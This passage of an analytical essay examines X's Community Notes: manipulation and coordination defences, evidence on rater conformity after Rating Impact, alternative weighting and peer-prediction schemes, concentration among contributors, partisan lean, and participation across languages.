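Blocking a good note can put an attacker's score at even less risk. If the attack keeps the note at Needs More Ratings, the note never gets a verdict, and the dishonest ratings never enter anyone's score. Columbia Journalism Review found Telegram campaigns against notes already on display, where attackers' scores are similarly shielded. Ratings given after a note becomes Helpful have full effect on the note, but they are too late to count as valid in the rater's score unless the note later flips to Not Helpful. The score therefore gives little protection against attackers whose records are otherwise good.

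Simulations also suggest that the system is vulnerable. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's public algorithm on artificial ratings and found that bad raters making up 5–20% of the pool could suppress helpful notes they targeted. The range depends on how they modeled honest and dishonest raters, so it does not measure how often such attacks succeed on X. Goyal and colleagues added simulated attacks to real rating data and found that their graded weights kept the scores of targeted notes much closer to the originals than the ordinary equation did.

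X also has defenses that do not depend on a person's match rate. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists detecting groups who rate together, predicting which notes will change status, and holding provisionally Helpful notes for a waiting period while they collect more ratings. In May 2025 X extended its checks to coordination between writers and raters. According to BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025), when the software finds unusual correlations between ratings, it prevents those ratings from helping a note become Helpful. That rule could catch a group whose members all have excellent records. As BetaNews quotes it, though, the rule covers only attempts to get notes displayed, not attempts to keep them hidden.

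## Whether rewarding agreement makes raters conform

Suppose a contributor thinks a note is weak but expects it to become Helpful. Marking it Not Helpful would probably lower their Rating Impact by a point, and marking it Helpful would probably raise it by one. The contributor can rate honestly and risk losing the point, choose the rating expected to match the outcome, or skip the note and rate something less divisive. When the scores were new, Social Media Today concluded that they would keep outliers out of the program.

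The temptation to conform is limited because people with a poor record can keep rating, although they can lose the right to write notes or have their ratings left out of the later scoring round. Neither penalty matters much to somebody who rates occasionally and doesn't want to write. Bridging weakens the temptation further, because a note that only the larger camp likes tends to stay at Needs More Ratings, where nobody loses points on it. People who want to write notes and dislike those that win support from both sides have the most reason to hide their opinions.

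### What changed in autumn 2022

Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for signs that contributors had started to conform. They took the public notes and ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 and reran X's basic algorithm for every week, using all the ratings up to that point, so each contributor had a rater factor that could change over time. They compared the periods before and after October 1, 2022, a few weeks after Twitter announced Rating Impact.

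The term "minority" refers to the smaller of the two camps. It is a minority only among Community Notes raters, and the algorithm does not identify it as left or right.

| Measure | Before October 1 | After October 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters in the minority camp | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Minority raters' average distance from the midpoint | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between viewpoint match and rating, among 1,202 established raters | 0.79 | 0.53 |
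| Posts on contested topics whose first note became Helpful | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Posts on uncontested topics whose first note became Helpful | 6.2% | 19.9% |

The minority camp shrank, and the people still in it moved toward the center. The correlation covers only people active both before and after the cutoff, so newcomers cannot explain its fall. Whether a rater and a note were on the same side predicted these people's ratings quite well before October, but much less well afterward.

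Notes on both kinds of topic became more likely to succeed, but notes on uncontested topics gained more. The difference was about 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 16) in the 12 weeks on either side of the cutoff, and grew to about 12 points in the following three months.

The researchers also tracked which notes 1,052 established contributors chose to rate. Relative to other contributors, minority raters' share of ratings on contested notes fell by 7.5 points, and their total number of ratings rose by about 14%, though that increase narrowly missed statistical significance. On these rough figures, minority raters may have rated as many contested notes as before and added more ratings of uncontested ones. For example, someone who used to give 61 of every 100 ratings to contested notes and now gives them 54% of 114 ratings still rates about 61 contested notes. The smaller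 share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that minority raters were avoiding arguments they expected to lose.

All the results by topic depend on how the researchers sorted the notes, which was difficult. They used an expanded version of X's keyword-based classifier and two methods based on language models. The three methods assigned the same topic to only 11% of the notes that all of them could classify. The researchers then decided which topics were contested, and some of their choices are debatable. For example, they counted arguments about whether Messi or Ronaldo is the better footballer as contested, but not climate change.

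These problems cast more doubt on the size of the change than on its direction. The contested share of ratings fell under all three methods, from 90% to 85% with the keyword classifier and from 78% to 50% with one of the language models. The researchers also tried ignoring the text and counting a note as contested if its estimated factor was among the most extreme fifth. By that measure, the success rate of contested notes fell from 14.3% to 8.0%, while that of other notes rose from 13.1% to 26.5%.

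### Was the new rule the cause?

For most of the period studied, the established contributors whose behavior changed could write notes without first earning five points. Twitter announced on December 21, in a statement quoted by BGR, that it was extending the five-point requirement to them. The correlation analysis ran until January 1, so they were exempt for 81 of the 92 days after the cutoff. The comparison of which notes people chose to rate ended about three days after the extension.

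Some established contributors may still have responded to the scores. They were already earning Rating Impact under the December terms, and they may have cared about the number or guessed that the rule would later apply to them. But they did not yet face the main penalty that is supposed to explain their behavior.

Newcomers faced the rule from their first day. Between October and January their average position barely moved, while established contributors moved 0.05 toward the majority. Alimohammadi and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that established contributors were adapting to a change the newcomers had never experienced. It could equally count against their explanation, because people who still need five points have the strongest reason to conform, yet the newcomers were split almost evenly between the two camps. However, the newcomers' positions are less certain because they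 had rated fewer notes. The size of the established contributors' shift also depends on which version of X's code is used. The minority share among them fell by 6.6 percentage points with the 2022 version and by 3.0 with the 2025 version.

Several other things changed at nearly the same time. Earlier in 2022, Twitter showed notes to only a small random group of American users. It opened them to everyone in the United States in early October, according to Poynter (2022), almost exactly at the study's cutoff. Twitter was also admitting larger groups of contributors. Elon Musk bought the company in late October, and Gizmodo reported on an updated version of Community Notes soon afterward. The midterm elections in November changed what people posted about.

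The timing matters most for the researchers' sharpest test, which measured how clearly the raters formed two separate clusters and found that the separation dropped abruptly at October 1. The sudden drop is good evidence that something happened around that date, but the test cannot show whether the cause was the new rule or the much larger audience. The test also used only the nine weeks on either side of that date, when established contributors were still exempt.

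Twitter also relaxed the standard for Helpful status around the time it introduced Rating Impact, as Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Comparing contested with uncontested topics would remove the effect of this change only if it raised both success rates equally. Suppose that 14 of every 100 uncontested notes had been just below the old standard, but only six of every 100 contested ones, because contested notes seldom get close. Lowering the standard would then raise the two success rates by 14 and six points, close to the observed increases of 13.7 and 6.5 points, even if nobody rated differently.

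The correlation may also have fallen because people rated fewer political notes and more notes on uncontested topics, such as fake storm photographs. Viewpoint would then predict their ratings less well overall, even if they judged every political note exactly as before. The researchers found that ratings did shift toward uncontested topics, so this is probably part of the explanation. Isolating conformity would require comparing ratings of equally contested notes.

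The December extension is a better experiment because some established contributors kept the right to write that day and others lost it. Researchers could compare people just above and just below the required scores to see whether only those below started to agree more with the verdicts. They could also test whether newcomers become more willing to disagree once they have their five points.

Contributors showed less disagreement after October 2022 and shifted their attention toward easier topics, but the evidence that Rating Impact caused these changes is weak. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that their topic comparisons are descriptive, but they claim more in their abstract and conclusion than the data support.

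### A model of conformity

Alimohammadi and colleagues also built a mathematical model of what would happen if contributors did conform. In it, a contributor dislikes misreporting a private judgment and also dislikes missing the expected verdict. If both costs grow with the square of the distance, the best rating is a weighted average:

a = w·p + (1 − w)·m

Here a is the rating the person gives, p is their private judgment, m is the verdict they expect, and w is the weight they put on their own judgment. A fully honest person has a w of 1. The researchers assume that w is lower for more contested notes, because people feel more pressure to anticipate the outcome.

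Take Ana and Ben again, with a contested note that Ana privately rates 0.8 and Ben 0.2. Both expect a verdict of 0.8, and both have a w of 0.4. Ana's rating stays at 0.8, but Ben's becomes

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56

On the actual three-point scale, Ben would probably answer Somewhat Helpful instead of Not Helpful. The gap between the two raters has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.24, so their viewpoints appear similar. Their average rating has risen from 0.5 to 0.68, so the note also appears better than the average of their opinions or an honest vote would suggest.

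If both had expected a verdict of 0.5, their ratings would have been 0.62 and 0.38. The average would have been correct, but the disagreement would still have looked much smaller than it was. Conformity therefore hides disagreement however well people guess the outcome, and it also distorts a note's average support when they guess badly.

The theorems describe what happens as the numbers of raters and notes grow very large. If everyone is honest, the scoring equation recovers each note's true helpfulness. If people conform, it settles on the wrong value for at least one note. The estimated viewpoints shift as well, and some members of the minority end up on the majority's side of the midpoint. For example, let the pool's average viewpoint be +0.2, and let people keep 60% of their own judgment on every note. Someone whose true position is −0.1 then gets an estimated position of

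0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × 0.2 = +0.02

The minority looks smaller than it is, even though nobody has changed their mind or left.

These results depend on strong assumptions: the scoring equation correctly describes people's private judgments, their errors are independent, the average viewpoint of the pool is known in advance, and every rating is equally likely to be missing. The last is far from true of volunteers who choose what to rate. For example, the study suggests that minority raters avoid contested notes, which would violate this assumption. More importantly, the theorems assume that raters conform and derive the consequences, so they cannot be used to determine whether Rating Impact makes people conform.

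One of the study's findings fits the model poorly. After October 2022, the algorithm's error in predicting the following week's ratings rose by 76%, which the researchers take as another sign of strategic rating. But raters who aim at the same expected verdict should usually become easier to predict. If a rater gives equal weight to a private judgment and a forecast of the verdict, and the two have independent random errors of equal size, the rating's random error has half the variance of an honest rating's. Conformity could raise the prediction error only if raters were very bad at guessing verdicts, or if it made the equation fit much worse. A simpler explanation is that the pool of raters became larger and more varied and rated a wider range of notes.

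### Rewarding predictability instead

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose rewarding raters for consistency instead of for matching verdicts. The software would fit the ordinary equation twice. In the second fit, it would weight each rater by the inverse of the variance of the first fit's errors in predicting their ratings.

The researchers tested the method on ratings from mid-2023 to mid-2024, using each week's estimates to predict the next week's ratings. The average error was 5.7% lower than with the ordinary equation, and the median error was 28% lower. This difference suggests that the method mostly improved predictions that were already fairly good and did not fix many of the large errors.

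A faster verdict would be useful. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which posts got about half as many reposts when a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer when it appeared after about 48 hours. They argue that a more predictive method would need fewer ratings and could display notes sooner, but they did not measure how long notes would take to appear.

They also did not compare their weights with weights based on agreement. The ordinary equation in their test required ten ratings from each person and five for each note, but it left out the filter that removes people with low rater helpfulness scores. The results therefore support weighting people by predictability rather than equally, but they do not establish that this works better than X's existing filter.

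### Does a predictable partisan deserve more weight?

Goyal and colleagues objected that partisans' ratings can be highly predictable yet reveal nothing about a note's quality. A small calculation shows when this would matter.

Suppose the true quality of notes varies with a variance of 0.04. A careful judge responds fully to quality but makes random errors with a variance of 0.10, close to the average the researchers found after October 2022. A partisan marks every note from one side Helpful and every note from the other Not Helpful. The equation captures the partisan's viewpoint perfectly, so the only errors come from ignoring quality, and their variance is 0.04. The weights are then

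- careful judge: 1 / 0.10 = 10
- partisan: 1 / 0.04 = 25

The partisan counts two and a half times as much. If one of each rates a note, and we ignore the rest of the fitting procedure, equal weighting recovers half of the note's true quality on average, because the partisan's rating contributes nothing. The new weighting recovers 10/35, or 29%, so it would be harder for good notes to reach the standard for display.

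The theorem behind the method excludes this case by assuming that every honest rating reflects the note's quality in full, plus viewpoint and random error. Under that assumption, people with smaller errors are more precise judges of quality, so weighting by inverse variance is the best choice. It is a poor choice if some people respond to quality much less than others, as Goyal and colleagues found.

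The method also gives raters a new incentive to rate as the equation predicts. Suppose our partisan has rated 20 notes and, for once, rates a note from the other side as good. If the equation predicted 0 and the rating is 1, that single exception raises the error variance from 0.04 to about 0.09 and cuts the person's weight by more than half. Bridging depends on such ratings, but a contributor who wanted to keep their influence would do better to rate with their own side.

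Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem assumes honest ratings and that they have not proved that their method gives people an incentive to rate honestly. A partisan whose ratings are predictable should keep an equal chance to object to a note, because a system that removes one side's objections cannot find common ground. But predictability is not a good reason to give that person extra weight in judging quality.

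### Rewarding honesty without a known answer

Economists and computer scientists have studied how to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. The simplest scheme, output agreement, rewards people when their answers match, and Rating Impact works in much the same way. Output agreement encourages honesty among people who expect others to share their opinion, but those who expect to be outvoted may do better by giving the answer they think most others will give. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) describes conditions in which rewarding matches between pairs of answers is enough to encourage honesty.

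Suppose that 80% of notes are good. Readers get a favorable impression of a good note 90% of the time and of a bad note 40% of the time. A rater with an unfavorable impression should conclude that the note has a 40% chance of being good, and therefore that the next reader has a 60% chance of liking it. If the rater is rewarded only for matching the next reader, they should answer Helpful.

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, removes that temptation by treating each answer as a forecast of someone else's and scoring the forecast. With the numbers above, Not Helpful counts as a forecast that the next reader has a 60% chance of answering Helpful, and Helpful counts as a forecast of 85%. If the penalty is the square of the forecast's error, the doubtful reader expects a penalty of 0.24 for answering honestly and 0.30 for answering Helpful.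 Someone with a favorable impression also does better by being honest. People with unpopular opinions no longer have to pretend, because the scheme already allows for others disagreeing with them.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains that this requires everyone to start with the same expectations and to receive a noisy signal of the same underlying fact. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) adds that a person's impression must be statistically related to the answer used to score it. Otherwise, people gain nothing by answering honestly and can do as well or better by always giving the same answer.

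*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) identifies two further obstacles. The organizer must know the shared starting expectations, which are the 80%, 90% and 40% in our example. Readers may also score better by agreeing to answer dishonestly. If all the readers in our example agree to answer Helpful every time, each loses only about 0.02 per note, while honest readers lose 0.15 on average. Nobody would gain by breaking the agreement, and the ratings would contain no information. Participants in laboratory experiments on peer prediction have not always told the truth.

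*Peer Truth Serum* (2017) describes a related scheme that awards more points for matching on an answer that people expected to be rare. If readers expect 80% of answers to be Helpful, two matching Helpful answers might earn 1.25 points each and two matching Not Helpful answers 5 points each. Our doubtful reader would then average 2 points by being honest (a 40% chance of 5) and 0.75 by pretending (a 60% chance of 1.25). The scheme still assumes that readers start with the same expectations, and that forming an opinion raises a person's estimate of how common that opinion is by a larger proportion than it raises their estimate for any other.

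Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks people to give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. They earn points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that is more common than people predicted. If people predict that 20% will answer Not Helpful and 40% do, that answer earns a bonus even though most people disagree with it. The organizer does not need to know people's expectations in advance, but respondents must all have the same ones, and the original version needs a large group. Honesty is again only one of several stable outcomes, and the prediction is an extra question for every respondent.

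X has used a similar idea to judge notes, though not to reward raters. Community Notes' documentation from March 2025 describes a rule that holds a note to a higher standard for becoming Helpful when ratings of "Incorrect" are "surprisingly popular" among people who were unlikely, according to the model, to give them. X estimates the expected ratings from past ones, so it does not have to ask contributors for predictions.

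These schemes would be harder to use for rewarding contributors. Peer prediction needs past data to estimate what people expect, and X has plenty. But Ana and Ben start with different expectations about a note on a tax plan, and their impressions depend on their politics as well as the note's quality. X could set different expectations for each viewpoint, using the rater factors it already estimates. But those factors come from the ratings the scheme would reward, so people could try to change how the system classified them. Organized groups could also still agree on their answers in advance.

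## Who volunteers and who does most of the rating

Rewards for honest rating can only influence people who take part, and most of X's hundreds of millions of users never do. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, since updated) reports that 1,408,000 people had written or rated at least one note by June 2026. The total had been 930,000 at the end of 2024. It includes people who have stopped contributing, which may be one reason it exceeds the 800,000 contributors X reported to Canadian members of Parliament.

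The table combines their counts with figures that Andreou and Sirivianos calculated from the public data of June 14, 2026. The rows based on 10 and 100 ratings cover only ratings of notes that had at least five ratings.

| Group | Number of people |
|---|---|
| X users who meet the entry conditions | Not in X's public data |
| Have ever written or rated a note | 1,408,000 |
| Have given at least 10 ratings | about 1,070,000 |
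| Took part in the past month | about 605,000 |
| Have given at least 100 ratings | about 380,000 |
| Write a note in a typical month | about 40,000 |
| Most active 1% of those with at least 10 ratings | about 10,700 |

Some of the people with 100 ratings may have left years ago, so one group may not fall entirely within another. Writing notes is much rarer than rating them. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* reported that more than 280,000 people had ever written a note, when almost 1.3 million had enrolled.

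About 1.4 million people have ever taken part, which would be 1.4% of eligible users if 100 million met the entry conditions. A random sample of that size would be ample, but these people volunteered. Roughly three-quarters of them have given fewer than 100 ratings.

### No data on age, sex or education

X's public data include no demographic information about contributors. They also lack locations and language tags, according to the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas' *A Deep Dive into X's Community Notes Report*. Researchers can infer a note's language from its text and a contributor's politics from their ratings, but they cannot tell from these data whether contributors are older, richer or better educated than other users.

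Researchers at Princeton University are trying to fill part of this gap. According to their consent form, *Part II*, adults in the United States can take part if they have written at least one note or given at least eight ratings. Participants receive $10 for uploading their X data and answering questions about their experiences and opinions. The upload includes their past notes and ratings, the accounts they follow and the posts they have liked. The team does not appear to have published any results yet.

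Even when it does, the participants will be volunteers from a pool of volunteers. People who distrust researchers or don't want to share their data will probably stay away. But because participants upload their past ratings, the researchers could check whether they are more active or more partisan than contributors in general, and adjust the results for those differences.

LITEM's questionnaire *Your Experience with Community Notes on X*, part of a French doctoral project, asks people why they rate notes. It has a similar limitation because anyone who has rated a note can respond.

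### A fifth of the raters give most of the ratings

*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how contributors divide the work. The preprint covers about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people, from January 2021 to December 2, 2025. A new version later appeared at the security conference ESORICS 2026 as *On the Vulnerability of Community Notes to Participation Concentration*.

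About 20% of the raters gave about 80% of the ratings. That means the busiest 260,000 people gave roughly 570 ratings each on average, and the other million or so gave about 35 each.

The researchers also calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everybody contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person does everything. It was 0.78 for the whole period. It rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.78 in 2022 and has stayed between 0.79 and 0.81 since. The preprint's conclusion describes activity as increasingly concentrated in a shrinking core, but the yearly figures do not support that for recent years.

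Andreou and Sirivianos found a slightly lower coefficient, 0.718, after leaving out people with fewer than ten ratings. In their data, the most active 1% gave 23.1% of the ratings and the most active 10% gave 61.5%. People in the top 1% gave an average of about 4,600 ratings each, compared with about 85 for people outside the top 10%.

Each rater can rate a note only once, so heavy raters gain influence by rating more notes. The median note in this dataset had 37 ratings. If the busiest tenth of raters spread their ratings evenly, they would supply about 23 of those 37.

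They do not spread their ratings evenly. Nudo and colleagues found that raters kept returning to notes on the same people's posts. To see how much of this would happen by chance, they shuffled the authors of the posts at random and fitted the same curve to the real and shuffled data:

N(r) = N_max × (1 − e^(−r/τ))

Here N(r) is the number of different authors a person has encountered after r ratings, N_max is the number at which the curve levels off, and τ determines how quickly it levels off. In the real data N_max was 428 and τ was 633, compared with 970 and 1,080 in the shuffled data. After 1,000 ratings, a typical rater would therefore have encountered about 340 authors instead of the 586 expected by chance.

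This could mean that contributors pursue particular opponents, or simply that they rate what they happen to see. Contributors see a prompt to rate when they come across a post with a proposed note, and people on social media come across the same accounts every day. Shuffling the authors removes the effects of those habits, along with those of differences in language and interests.

### The busiest raters lean Republican

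To estimate the raters' politics, Nudo and colleagues used notes on posts whose authors other researchers had labeled as Democratic or Republican. This gave them 18.2 million ratings, about a tenth of the total. They counted each rating as for or against the post's author. For example, if a note calls a post misleading, a Helpful rating counts against the author and a Not Helpful rating counts in the author's favor.

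For everyone with at least 30 ratings, they then calculated

L = [(a_D − p_D) + (p_R − a_R)] / (a_D + p_D + a_R + p_R)

Here a is the number of ratings against authors, p is the number in their favor, and D and R show whether the authors are Democrats or Republicans. Scores run from −1 (completely Democratic) to +1 (completely Republican).

Suppose someone rates 40 notes that each call a post misleading, 20 on Democrats' posts and 20 on Republicans' posts. They mark all 20 notes on Democrats' posts as Helpful, but only 10 of the notes on Republicans' posts, and reject the other 10. Their score is (20 + 10 − 10)/40 = 0.5, which indicates a clear Republican lean.

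The whole pool leaned slightly Democratic (mean −0.08, median −0.11), but the most active tenth of raters leaned clearly Republican. The most active tenth was also more polarized than the least active. Ashman's D measures how far apart two groups in a distribution are, and a value above 2 indicates two distinct groups. It was about 2.8 for the least active tenth and 4.17 for the most active.

A pool of raters can lean one way when everyone counts equally and the other way when people are weighted by how many ratings they give. The preprint does not report an average score for the busiest tenth of raters, but suppose it were +0.28 and everyone else averaged −0.12. The average person would score −0.08, as in the real pool. If the busiest tenth gave 60% of the ratings, the average weighted by ratings would be +0.12.

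The score, L, is a rough measure of partisanship because it also depends on which notes people rate and whether those notes are right. Someone who rates 30 accurate notes on misleading posts by Republicans and marks them all Helpful gets a score of −1 without making a biased judgment. The researchers describe L as a proxy. It also covers only people who rated notes about American partisans, so we can learn little from it about contributors in Japan or Brazil.

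Andreou and Sirivianos used a different method and also found sharper division among active raters. In their version of X's scoring model, two distinct camps appeared only among people with at least 50 ratings. Part of that pattern comes from the model itself, which places people with short records near the middle. Nudo and colleagues' score doesn't pull people toward the middle in this way, so their result makes it more likely that the difference is real.

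### What happens without the ten busiest raters

Nudo and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on the most active raters. They reran X's published scoring code without the ratings of the top 10, then the top 100, and so on up to the top 10,000. They lifted the two-week lock so that the code could change the status of any note.

Removing ten people caused 4,587 of the 152,565 Helpful notes (3%) to lose that status and another 7,768 notes to stop being Not Helpful. Removing 10,000 people had a much larger effect. Of the notes that were Not Helpful either with or without those people, only 69% were Not Helpful in both cases.

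The preprint puts these 10,000 people at about 0.007% of raters, but they are 0.77% of the 1.3 million. The researchers added a percent sign to the fraction 0.0077 without multiplying it by 100. Ten people are about 0.00077% of the pool, so the finding about them is still striking. Ten people with the average of around 140 ratings each could have rated at most about 1,400 notes between them.

The experiment is good evidence that Community Notes depends heavily on the work of very few people. It is weaker evidence that their politics decide which notes the public sees, because many notes barely meet the standard for display. For example, the flood photograph note barely passes with 36 ratings. X hides a displayed note when its score falls below 0.39, and this note would fall below that if it lost five ratings, no matter who gave them.

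The researchers could have separated the two explanations by removing the same number of ratings at random and comparing the results. The preprint does not report such a test, or whether the notes that lost their status had favored one party. The simulation also cannot account for how other contributors would respond if the busiest raters left. Some might rate more, particularly if X sent them the notes that needed ratings.

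### Writers come and go

A small group also writes a large share of the notes. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.8 million notes written up to July 2025. The most active 1% of writers wrote 28% of them and the top 10% wrote 58%, with a Gini coefficient of 0.68.

The work within a single month has become more evenly shared, with the monthly coefficient falling to about 0.5 since late 2023. The two figures are compatible because small differences add up when some people stay and others leave. If one person writes two notes a month for two years and another writes two notes in one month and then quits, they contribute equally in the month they overlap, but the first ends up with 48 notes and the second with two.

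Helpful notes are concentrated among fewer writers than notes overall. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that the top 1% of writers since January 2024 had produced 36% of all Helpful notes. Their data run to June 2026, when AI writers were already producing many of these notes, so a few automated accounts may explain some of the concentration.

Many writers don't stay long. Of those who wrote their first note in the first half of 2023, 46% were still writing a year later and 29% two years later. Newer groups have left faster, with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024 still writing after a year. New arrivals have kept the number of writers near 40,000 a month, compared with more than 250,000 active editors a month on Wikipedia, which also relies on volunteers.

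Writers might leave because X never displays most of their notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested this by comparing people whose first note scored just above the threshold for display with people whose first note scored just below it. They estimate that display raised the chance of writing a second note by 9.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3.3-point decrease to a 23.5-point increase. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an earlier version of the paper for a 5% increase in retention, but in the updated version Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues treat the effect as unclear.

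When a fault in May 2025 briefly hid all notes from the public, the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level, so many people evidently continued without a public audience. These figures mostly concern note writers, and raters may join and leave in a different pattern.

### Participation by language

Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages*, classified 671,358 notes written between September 2024 and June 2025, after X had opened the program worldwide. The notes were in 79 languages, but 62% were in English. English, Spanish, Japanese, Portuguese and French together made up more than 90%.

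The number of X users who speak a language explains only part of this. India is among the countries that post most on X, yet contributors wrote fewer than 700 notes in Indian languages, although X opened the program there only in April 2024 and many Indian contributors may write in English. Comparisons between countries that joined at the same time are more informative. Germany and Italy both joined in June 2023 and have similar levels of activity on X, but contributors wrote 14,891 notes in German and 3,224 in Italian. They wrote more than twice as many notes in Hebrew as in Arabic, although Israel and several Arabic-speaking countries joined together in November 2023.

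Stewart and colleagues could not determine the cause. Some communities may share fewer checkable claims, while others may have fewer reliable sources to link to or less free time for unpaid work. The software that identified languages was also less reliable for rare ones.

A shortage of raters can keep notes hidden. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the median note in Greek script had 19 ratings, about half as many as the median note overall. X published 7.8% of the Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes. After the researchers adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%, so the lower rate came mostly from a lack of raters.

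### Partisan choices

Contributors decide which posts to write about and which notes to rate, and their politics influence both. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand found evidence of this in 2022, when the program was still the Birdwatch pilot. According to a summary by Mohammadi and colleagues, contributors judged posts by political opponents more negatively and were more likely to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful. The pilot was limited to the United States, and fewer than 1,000 people wrote notes in most months, so its results may not apply to today's much larger pool of contributors.

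Andreou and Sirivianos found a similar pattern among writers in more recent data. They matched nearly two million notes to their writers, including only writers who had also rated other notes. They found that 71% of the notes fell on the writer's own side of the main line of disagreement, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of this may reflect contributors' interests, since they tend to write and rate notes on the same subjects.

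Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 that Community Notes flagged posts by Republicans as misleading 2.3 times as often as posts by Democrats. Nudo and colleagues, citing that work, write that neither biased raters nor the makeup of X's users can by itself explain the pattern.

The ratio is sometimes taken as a sign of whether the raters are fair or representative, but it combines several things:

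flagged posts = all posts × share that are misleading × share of those that receive a note × share of those notes that pass

Suppose both parties post equally often and raters treat notes on their posts alike. The ratio will be 2.3 if Republicans' posts are misleading 2.3 times as often as Democrats' and writers write notes on the same share of each party's misleading posts. It will also be 2.3 if both parties' posts are misleading equally often but writers write notes on 23% of Republicans' misleading posts and 10% of Democrats'.

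Bridging makes it hard for raters from one side to get a note displayed on their own, which is a good reason to doubt that partisan rating alone produced the difference. But bridging cannot correct for notes that nobody wrote. Even a representative pool would flag Republicans more often if they posted more misleading claims, so the ratio is not evidence of whether the actual pool resembles X's users. The ratio also doesn't simply follow the politics of the busiest raters, who lean Republican on Nudo and colleagues' measure.

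### What other users ask contributors to check

The request feature, which X introduced in the summer of 2024, lets researchers compare contributors' priorities with those of a wider group. By March 2025, about 1.49 million people had made a request, according to *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025). There were 1.15 million contributors at the time.

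In *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media*, Pilarski and Pröllochs (2026) compared 558,190 notes calling a post misleading with an equal number of randomly selected requests for notes, all from roughly the first year of the request feature.

| Posts that people chose | Notes | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Average views | 2.2 million | 4.8 million |
| Average followers of the author | 2.7 million | 5.9 million |
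| About politics and government | 50.7% | 58.0% |
| About sports, entertainment or celebrities | 22.7% | 18.7% |
| In English | 56.5% | 75.6% |

People who requested notes focused on famous accounts and widely seen posts. Contributors covered a broader range, including many more posts in Spanish and French, so they may catch errors that few people would report while leaving some of the most visible posts unchecked. The language difference may be partly because fewer people outside English-speaking countries knew about the request button, which was still being piloted.

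The political gap appears again among posts that several people wanted checked. *Request a Note*, by Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, covers 98,685 English-language posts with at least five requests each. Contributors wrote notes on 53.6% of them. The odds of receiving a note were 28% lower for political posts than for others, even after the researchers accounted for how misleading an AI model judged each post to be and how much opinion it contained.

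Contributors may find political posts harder to check, or they may have learned that notes on divisive subjects rarely reach Helpful status. Requests can change their choices somewhat. Chuai and colleagues found that top writers, who can see requests, wrote about political posts more often after a post had reached five requests. Pilarski and Pröllochs estimated that displaying a request raised the rate at which top writers wrote notes by 32% (95% confidence interval 6% to 64%). But requests often arrive too late to have this effect. The median post in Chuai and colleagues' data took 13.4 hours to collect five requests, while the median first note appeared after 8.2 hours.

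Contributors were also slightly more likely to write notes on requested posts by Republican-leaning authors. Chuai and colleagues estimated the politics of each post's author from the public figures the author followed, on a scale from −1 for Democrats to +1 for Republicans. The average was 0.02 for requested posts that received notes and −0.10 for those that did not. In their model, moving from the Democratic end of the scale to the Republican end raised the odds of receiving a note by about 11%.

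Pilarski and Pröllochs conclude that contributors do not fully represent X's wider user base. That is probably right, but people who request notes are volunteers too, and some may use requests to target opponents. To find out what users in general want checked, X would have to show the same posts to a random sample of them and ask which need a note.

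## Whether the scoring corrects for an unrepresentative pool

Even if contributors differ from other X users, the scoring could correct for some of the difference. It corrects fairly well when one camp has more volunteers than the other, but it can't correct for volunteers who think differently from the people in their camp who never joined.

### Unequal camps

In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the designers recalls that the team wanted from the start to identify notes that people across the political spectrum would find helpful. The designers also thought it naive to add up votes when anyone could read the code and the data. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), Twitter switched from voting to bridging on February 28, 2022.

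Suppose that X's users divide evenly into Ana's camp and Ben's camp, and that 80% of Ana's camp and 40% of Ben's would approve of a certain note. Overall, 60% of users approve. If four-fifths of the contributors come from Ana's camp, a simple vote among them gives

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%

If Ben's camp supplied four-fifths of the contributors instead, the vote would come out at 48%, a shift of 24 points even though nobody had changed their mind.

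A rule that measures approval in each camp separately and uses the lower figure gives 40% in every case, because the result depends on the approval rate in Ben's camp, not on how many of its members joined.

| Who rates the note | Ana's camp | Ben's camp | Simple vote | Less favorable camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| A pool with four-fifths from Ana's camp | 80% | 40% | 72% | 40% |
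| The same pool, but Ben's camp's volunteers are unusually favorable | 80% | 60% | 76% | 60% |

This helps a program that cannot control who applies. It also limits how much influence very active people gain by rating more notes, since more ratings from one camp mostly add evidence about that camp. But when Nudo and colleagues removed the heavy raters, they found that these raters still matter a great deal in practice.

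A small camp makes the result less certain. If a note has 30 ratings, Ben's camp supplies 15 of them in a balanced pool but only six in the lopsided one. When 40% of the camp approves of the note, the chance that at least two-thirds of its raters will like it is about 18% with six randomly chosen members and about 3% with 15.

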